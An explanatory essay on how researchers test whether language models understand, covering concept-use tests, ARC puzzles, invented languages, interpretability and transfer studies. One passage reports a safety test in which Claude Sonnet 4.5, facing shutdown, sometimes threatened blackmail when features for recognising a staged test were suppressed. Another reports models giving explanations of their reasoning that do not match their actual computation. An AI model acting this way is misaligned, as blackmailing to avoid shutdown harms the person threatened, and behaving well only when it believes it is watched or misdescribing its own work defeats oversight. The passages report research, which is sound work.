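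Some of the failures may come from partial rules that three examples are too few to exclude. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the puzzles, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of them. That rose to 58% when each puzzle had 24 examples instead of three. The team checked by hand that three examples were enough to identify each rule, but did not report human scores on the new puzzles, so it is unknown how often a person would solve all ten grids.

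Even ten test grids would not expose every shortcut. In one of the original ConceptARC puzzles, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule fitted the examples and would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. To expose it, someone would have to guess the shortcut and draw a stack in which the bottom shape fills the largest share of its rectangle.

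### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Examiners face the same problem with people, and they can usually solve it with a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

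The paper makes this precise. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people may hold. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of strings such that:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

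A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have understood the concept. This holds only for interpretations in F_h. A model might have some other interpretation that agrees with f\* on every keystone question but differs from it on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that were said to be all facade. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, no shortcut available to people can pass a keystone set, but the pass rate for shortcuts available to models is unknown.

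In their main experiment, they treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of each concept, write their own examples, and edit other examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

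GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming. Across all seven models, the reported failure rates after a correct definition were 55% for classifying, 40% for writing and 40% for editing. The models got only about 28% of the classification questions wrong, but the paper doubles that error rate so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%.

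One objection is that giving a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that some students pass exams by memorizing definitions they don't deeply understand. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated something similar and ran a further analysis that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This only modestly improved the models' later performance. Their measure was strict, though, because a model had to get ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

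People might also fail the same questions. The paper answers this objection with examples of mistakes that it claims no person who understood the concept would make. Some are persuasive, but the paper reports no human scores. The psychology questions used Reddit posts labeled by behavioral scientists, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether a given post shows it. A simple experiment would be to give the same questions to people who define the concepts correctly. Without it, the claim that these failures are unlike human ones rests on judgment. The results do show that a correct definition from one of these models was limited evidence that it could use the concept.

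Another of the paper's tests needs no assumption about people. A model writes something that is, or deliberately isn't, an example of a concept, then has to say in a separate conversation whether the text is an example. Inconsistency is scored on a scale where 100% means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 64% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model added for this test, scored only 3% and DeepSeek-R1 4%. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was still unreliable, failing 52% of the editing questions.

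None of these models is current, and the same concepts have apparently not been put to newer ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, carried the idea over to 400 public ARC puzzles and tested five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
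- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. Individual models dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles the team made for the study, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

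Part of the drop is expected because a model had to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five 59% of the time if the chances were independent. On the public puzzles, the models did 7 to 19 points better than their scores on the separate tests would predict under independence, because a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. Chance also affected the results. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. A model that seems unable to use a rule it knows may therefore sometimes have failed to find the rule again. As in the original study, people did not take the five tests.

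Beger and colleagues also checked whether varied questions expose more failures than repeated ones. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of one test. This is weak support for varying the questions, and the difference nearly disappeared (15.0% compared with 14.4%) when they left out the test of making up a new example.

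### Languages that no one has written

Controls can also support a claim that a system has an ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses potemkin understanding alongside other signs of shallowness and concludes that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". The claim that this understanding is real needs evidence as much as the claim that it is uneven.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues looked for such evidence. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, and many people now use it for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words or letters tend to appear together. To test a strong version of that view, Zimmerman's team described invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in them without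 seeing any examples. The rules called for text that is very unusual in any natural language, so a model following the instructions would produce different text from one following familiar patterns.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Qwen3 (with step-by-step reasoning on and off), OLMo-2 and a base version of Llama-3, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule.

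The clearest control concerns letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might use such pairs simply because they were in the prompt, so the team used three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary English story but listed the rare pairs. The third gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If the models were only echoing the prompt, the two prompts with the list should have had similar effects.

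They had very different effects. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that were on the list, after the team removed commentary in English.

| | Ordinary story | List shown, English story | List used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Merely showing the list had a small effect, so some echoing happens, but echoing cannot explain the results in the last column. The exception was Llama-3, whose use of the rare pairs did not differ reliably between the two prompts that contained the list.

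In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When a second version of the instructions required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all five models produced less similar pairs. This goes against the strong tendency of neighboring verbs in ordinary text to be related.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems under 15 or more rules. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so a model that copied the ending would get the tense wrong. In the more difficult version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer in that version was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer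 key exactly.

These exact matches are strong evidence even though they were rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system working from the meaning of the instructions would produce an exact match 5% of the time, and one relying on surface patterns 0.1% of the time. If the two kinds of system start out equally likely, a single exact match raises the probability that the system is working from meaning to 98%. A single failure lowers it only to about 49%, because both kinds nearly always fail. A test like this can therefore support a claim that a system has an ability, but it is almost useless for showing that the ability is absent.

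The team's other measure for the translations is weaker evidence. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did on the easier version, but a system might do that by copying pieces of the prompt. Memorization is unlikely to explain the exact matches. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so the search is only indirect evidence for that model.

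Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof of abstraction based on meaning, and say it is not evidence of understanding equivalent to a person's. They agree that the models rely on learned patterns, but argue that some of those patterns must be more abstract than sequences of letters or words. People did not attempt the tasks, so the study does not show how well a person would do.

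The team did not test the leading models of 2026. This matters little for their conclusion, because a single case of a model working from the meaning of an instruction is enough to show that it is possible. The age of the models matters more for the potemkin study, because a failure rate applies only to the models tested. Both studies tested GPT-4o. It used the rare letter pairs when the instructions called for them and mostly left them out otherwise, but it also failed 38% of the time when asked to write examples of concepts it had correctly defined. These results are compatible. The first is evidence against the claim that GPT-4o only echoes surface patterns, and the second is evidence against treating its definitions as proof that it can use the concepts.

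## What looking inside the system adds

Control experiments rule out shortcuts one at a time by comparing answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that no set of answers could prove that a machine is intelligent. If he is right, whether a system understands also depends on how it produces its answers. Researchers can now examine part of that process in language models, and it sometimes differs from the model's own explanation.

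### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first improves the idea by dropping the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and considering a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

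He then described a machine that meets this definition. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from that conversation. It repeats the search each time the person replies. The machine could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers thought of all its replies in advance, including any clever puns.

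The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. By Block's rough figures, there might be 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition. This reply succeeds against the definition but is less useful for judging real systems, because a machine that nobody could build cannot explain an actual conversation. Looking up answers is a realistic explanation only when there are few possible questions or the answers are already in the training data.

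Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they talked and behaved as people do but processed information very differently. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible answers don't count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing his machine lacks. His argument is a good reason to look inside a system, but researchers can't learn from it what they should find there.

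### Whether a different standard for machines is a bias

People judge one another by behavior, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine. In a 2026 *Nature* commentary arguing that AGI has arrived, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues said that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and that the same should apply to artificial systems (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

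The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on that page that people start from their own case and credit others with intelligence when they have reason to think that something "appropriately similar" is going on in them. Knowing that an answer came from a human brain, without help from a phone, is part of that reason. He compared this with recognizing fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

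Few students could memorize thousands of exam answers, but a language model may have trained on that many, so the same correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from the model. Maudlin is right that this is ordinary reasoning from evidence, not bias.

But this only justifies lower confidence. A shopper who suspects that a fruit is an imitation should cut it open before declaring it fake. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could persuade him, Maudlin said no, citing the look-up table. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's machine shows that an unintelligent system with good answers is possible, but whether a language model is such a system depends on how it works. Maudlin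 also concedes that nobody understands how people produce good answers, which makes "appropriately similar" hard to apply.

Chen and colleagues' comparison has a weakness too. People judge each other by their behavior partly because they have little other evidence. But researchers can inspect and change every number in a language model's calculation, and what they find could support a claim of understanding as easily as undermine it.

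### What would count as understanding

The evidence researchers should look for depends on what understanding is. If it is a disposition or capacity to answer well, the best evidence is the system's answers to a wide range of questions, including questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. Chen and colleagues take this view of one part of understanding when they say having a world model requires only the ability to answer such questions. On this account, looking inside the system is useful mainly for predicting how well it will answer questions nobody has asked yet.

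Other philosophers hold that understanding a subject requires an internal model of it, with states inside the system that represent things and their relations and that the system uses to work out its answers. Block's machine would fail this requirement. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take a similar approach, starting from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect.

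A stricter account also requires words to be linked to the things they are about. Its supporters would ask how a system's internal states came to correspond to real bridges, for example through perception or action. Correct answers and a well-organized internal model would not be enough, because a system trained on text might only have a model of how people write about bridges. Beckmann and Queloz cite a reply by the philosophers Mollo and Millière, who argue that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them the function of representing something. A state with that function can be right or wrong about the world. A critic could answer that training selects for predicting text, so their function might be to represent only text. Experiments on internal states can't easily resolve that disagreement, and they are most directly relevant to whether a system has an internal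 model.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of stages called layers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to a widely used hypothesis, the model represents a property, such as being about a particular bridge, as a direction in that space. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

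To look for a property they already have in mind, they can train a probe, a small separate program that learns to detect the property from the numbers. A linear probe calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers, w is the direction the probe has learned and b is a fixed adjustment. A positive score means that the property is present. To find features they haven't thought of, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They then check which texts activate each feature most strongly and name it accordingly. Researchers still debate the method's reliability, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, because some of the features it finds may be statistical artifacts.

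Reading a model's internal state shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it. A barometer's needle predicts rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers change the state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized an answer to the question about Dallas would not need a feature representing the state.

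It matters that the new answer was the capital of California, because random damage also changes a model's answers but would be unlikely to produce that one. Very strong alterations are harder to interpret, since they can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. They show what a feature can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. The lowest, conceptual understanding, means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held it at ten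 times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but the change was so extreme that it is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation.

The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, requires tracking facts, including facts that change. The evidence for this tier comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and turn them to their own color. One move can change the color of many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

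In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It still chose legal moves in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. The team then trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers, and got an error rate as low as 1.7%. But only complicated probes succeeded, so a skeptic could say that the probes were computing much of the board state themselves. Nanda and colleagues answered much of this objection by labeling discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Simple linear probes could then predict the board almost perfectly.

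Both teams then altered the internal board, for example by changing the color of a disc, and the model chose moves that were legal only in the altered position. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT had a model of the board and used it. But the evidence covers only a 64-square board, and even there the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

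The highest tier, principled understanding, means finding a rule that unifies many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a loop of 113, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, few enough to store in a look-up table. At first, the network memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

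The team found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to combine angles using rules from trigonometry, such as:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then gave every possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. Larger values of k separate neighbors better but give high scores to some answers farther away. The network combined five values of k, and only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

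The finished network's accuracy on new sums was enough to show that it was not looking up its answers. Examining its internals revealed the rule it used and when that rule had formed. The team disabled different parts of the network at different points in training and found that the general method was in place before accuracy on new sums peaked. Accuracy then rose as training removed the memorized answers, so the earlier test scores had understated what the network had learned.

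Large language models are less tidy, and Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running in parallel. For example, researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are plausible can override it. Finding a good mechanism in a model therefore doesn't establish that the mechanism produced a particular answer. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that most results so far explain narrow behaviors, such as addition or responses to a landmark, and not complex abilities such as reasoning. Anyone who cites internal evidence for understanding should say which task it covers.

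### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows this mixture. Anthropic's researchers traced how the model answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum as roughly 92. Another finds the last digit from the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts unrelated to arithmetic exercises. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model was therefore reusing part of a general method, and had not just stored the answer to one sum.

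When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9, but the paths the researchers traced include no carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do them by getting answers right. The researchers could have missed a carrying step, since Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

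An unusual method does not in itself count against understanding, as Block's Martians illustrate. The estimate and the last digit both reflect real facts about how numbers add up. But the method can affect where an ability fails. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes models' trouble with adding large numbers to their writing digits from left to right, while carrying goes from right to left. Knowing this helps a tester choose sums that are likely to expose the problem.

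### Whether a model can explain itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's explanation of an answer is just the output of another run of the model. The new run produces text that suits the request, but that text need not describe the activity that produced the original answer. This is a good reason to doubt, for example, the rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles. Some explanations could still be accurate, because the new run might draw on some of the same internal states as the original.

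Reasoning that a model writes before answering may be more reliable, since the answer can depend on it, but it can also mislead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what researchers saw inside the model. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it worked backward and wrote steps that led to the hinted result. When the researchers changed the hint, the cosine answer changed to match, but the square root answer stayed correct. Anyone can vary a hint in this way without access to the model's internals.

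In July 2026 Anthropic published evidence that models can report some of their internal states accurately. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes how the researchers found these states. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to say that word now or later, averaging across a thousand prompts.

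Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the experiments. In one, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the patterns for their influence on what the model says.

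The tests of silent reasoning are more informative. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, to the correct ones for China. The states that Claude can report are therefore also ones it uses to work out answers.

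According to Anthropic, these patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. With them removed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

A test with a Spanish passage shows that a model's report can differ from its behavior. After the researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A model's account of the steps in a reasoning problem may therefore deserve more trust than its account of a well-practiced skill, though these experiments did not measure how accurate its everyday explanations are.

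All this is Anthropic's research on its own models, although it has released code that others can use on open-weight models. It also invited outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to how the human brain is thought to share information between its specialized systems. They wrote after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and they interpret the findings but did not independently replicate them.

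The same technique can reveal a rival explanation for a test result. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers turned off these patterns and others related to being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior in the original test may therefore have depended partly on recognizing that the situation was staged, which its answers alone would not have shown.

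## How far the result transfers

Claims that a system can read or reason cover much more than one narrow task, such as adding 36 and 59, or any single test. A result supports such a claim only if it transfers, meaning that the system also succeeds on tasks or in settings that differ from those of the original test. Marcus and Davis's sixth question and Mitchell's third principle both concern transfer. How to interpret a success or failure depends on how much the new task differs from the original.

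| Distance | What success makes unlikely | What failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same item, reworded or rearranged | The system only recognized the exact text | Wording affects it, or the new wording is less clear |
| 2. The same problem with new numbers or symbols | It remembered the answer | It relied on familiar material, or the new version is harder |
| 3. New items written after training ended | It had seen the items, though near copies remain possible | It had seen the old items, or the new ones are harder |
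| 4. Another test of the same ability | It used a shortcut peculiar to one test | The ability is narrow, or the tests measure different things |
| 5. Real use | The result depended on test conditions | Any of the above, or trouble with missing information or with users |

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell also asks how often a system gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It makes sense to check this first, because if a model changes 5% of its answers when the question stays the same, a 5% change after rewording is no evidence that the wording matters.

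### How to read a drop in score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 92% of 200 original questions correctly and 78% of 200 altered ones. The drop is 14 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.14 ± 0.07

or about 7 to 21 points. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that. With only 50 questions of each kind, the same scores would give an interval from about 0 to 28 points, and the drop could be an accident.

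The altered questions may also be harder. Suppose people score 90% on the originals and 88% on the altered versions. Their 2-point drop estimates the added difficulty, which leaves about 12 points of the model's 14-point drop unexplained by difficulty. The 12-point figure is less certain than the 14-point one because human scores also vary by chance. If people gave 200 answers on each set of questions, the interval for the 12 points would run from about 3 to 21.

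When each altered question is a version of an original, comparing them in pairs is better. Say the model got 34 questions right only in the original form and 6 right only in the altered form. The net loss is still 28 questions, or 14 points, but the interval narrows to about 8 to 20 points because both sets contain the same mix of easy and hard problems. The 6 gains also suggest that a few of the 34 losses were ordinary variation.

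### How to detect contamination

A drop in score on altered items is often a sign of contamination, but searching the training data for the test items is a more direct check. Zimmerman and colleagues did this with phrases from their invented languages. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, and a search for exact phrases misses translations and paraphrases.

Another way to check whether a model was trained on a published question is to give it the first half and see whether it writes the second half word for word. If it does this for a long and unusual question, its training data almost certainly included the text. Failure is weak evidence that the text wasn't included, since a model can retain an answer without retaining the wording.

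Evaluators can also compare scores on published items with scores on new ones of equal difficulty, though it is hard to make the difficulty equal. Models did much worse on Beger and colleagues' 50 new ARC puzzles than on the public ones, which either contamination or harder puzzles could explain. Success on unpublished items is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not have memorized the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3.

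### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers in 50 different ways, producing 50 new versions of the same 100-question test.

If a model had no special familiarity with the original questions, its score on them should resemble another random draw from the distribution of its 50 scores on the new versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of that distribution. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. But the 21 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants,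 nearly every model would score higher on them even without contamination.

The team also treated the spread in scores between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Google's Gemma2-9B, scores on the best and worst versions differed by more than 12 points. But a model with a steady 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests. The spread alone is therefore weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

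In GSM-Symbolic, adding a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%. The paper concluded that the models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. But results varied by model, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell only negligibly when just the names and numbers changed.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. They found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original team had thought the range was much the same. To separate the two effects, they used a statistical model of roughly this form, where p is the chance of a right answer:

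log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline for the question + b × altered + c × digit load

"Altered" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The digit load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so a question containing 12 and 300 has a load of 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. If b is still clearly negative with the digit load in the equation, larger numbers can't be the whole explanation.

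When the analysis left out the digit load, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Including it removed the significance for 4 of those 8. Microsoft's small model phi-2 seemed to have trouble mainly with the arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it could write Python code to do the calculation. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

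This weakens the general claim that language models cannot reason, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models transferred perfectly. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out the versions with irrelevant clauses, so the largest drops in the original study remain unexplained.

Stronger models have since done well on the basic test. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B had little room left to improve on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Small models still struggle. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic and 79.6% after training that focused on the logical relationships in a problem. In both cases it scored higher on GSM8K.

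*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, at several strengths. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording, but they did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to decline to answer.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) bases its predictions on how language models learn. A system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common on the internet, even if neither changes the procedure for solving the task.

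Shift ciphers are a good test of how far a result transfers. Moving each letter forward 13 places turns "cat" into "png", and moving each letter 12 places turns it into "omf". The method is the same, but the 13-place version is much more common online. Models from 2023 did better on common versions of tasks than on rare ones, and better when the answer was a likely sentence.

The same researchers then tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters.

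Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the team made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare acronym task than for the common one, even though its scores on the two were nearly equal. When a model scores near the top of a scale, harder items and the amount of reasoning it writes can both show whether a result has fully transferred.

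McCoy and colleagues report no human scores. People, too, might find a cipher easier to decode when the message makes sense, which would make the effect of likely answers less specific to language models. The o1 results date from 2024 and don't show how large either effect is in 2026 models.

### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023 three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string analogy. In a simple example, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m".

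Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 263 people and three GPT models similar problems in invented alphabets. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places in some alphabets and replaced letters with symbols in others. They wrote out the alphabet in each problem they gave the models. On the simple problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply in the unfamiliar ones. On problems with one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, the averages were closer. People scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%.

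Lewis and Mitchell also tested number puzzles in which the solver fills a blank in a three-by-three grid. The original puzzles always had the blank at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Relative to people, as calculated in the worked example, GPT-4 dropped about 39 points. It had correctly located the blank in all nine trials of a separate check, so it probably hadn't misread the layout.

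Replacing the digits with symbols had almost no effect on GPT-4, which scored 79.2%. Moving the blank may have changed the task more for GPT-4, because a language model works by continuing text, and filling a blank in the last position is a continuation. People would probably see the symbols as the bigger change, so their sense of how much a task has changed is only a rough guide to how much it has changed for a model.

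Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled alphabets had tested counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to track positions in a list, which language models did poorly. When the psychologists let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people on 120 scrambled-alphabet problems. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the letter before or after another in the new alphabets, so counting probably explains only part of the failure.

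Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, added children to the comparison. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, they tested adults, children aged 7 to 9 and four language models on five problems in each of three alphabets. The third alphabet was a list of symbols beginning "\* @ % !".

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
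| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

By this measure, three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, or came close to adults, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. Claude 3.5 could identify the symbols before and after a given symbol about as well as it could do this with letters, so trouble finding its place in the list doesn't explain its drop.

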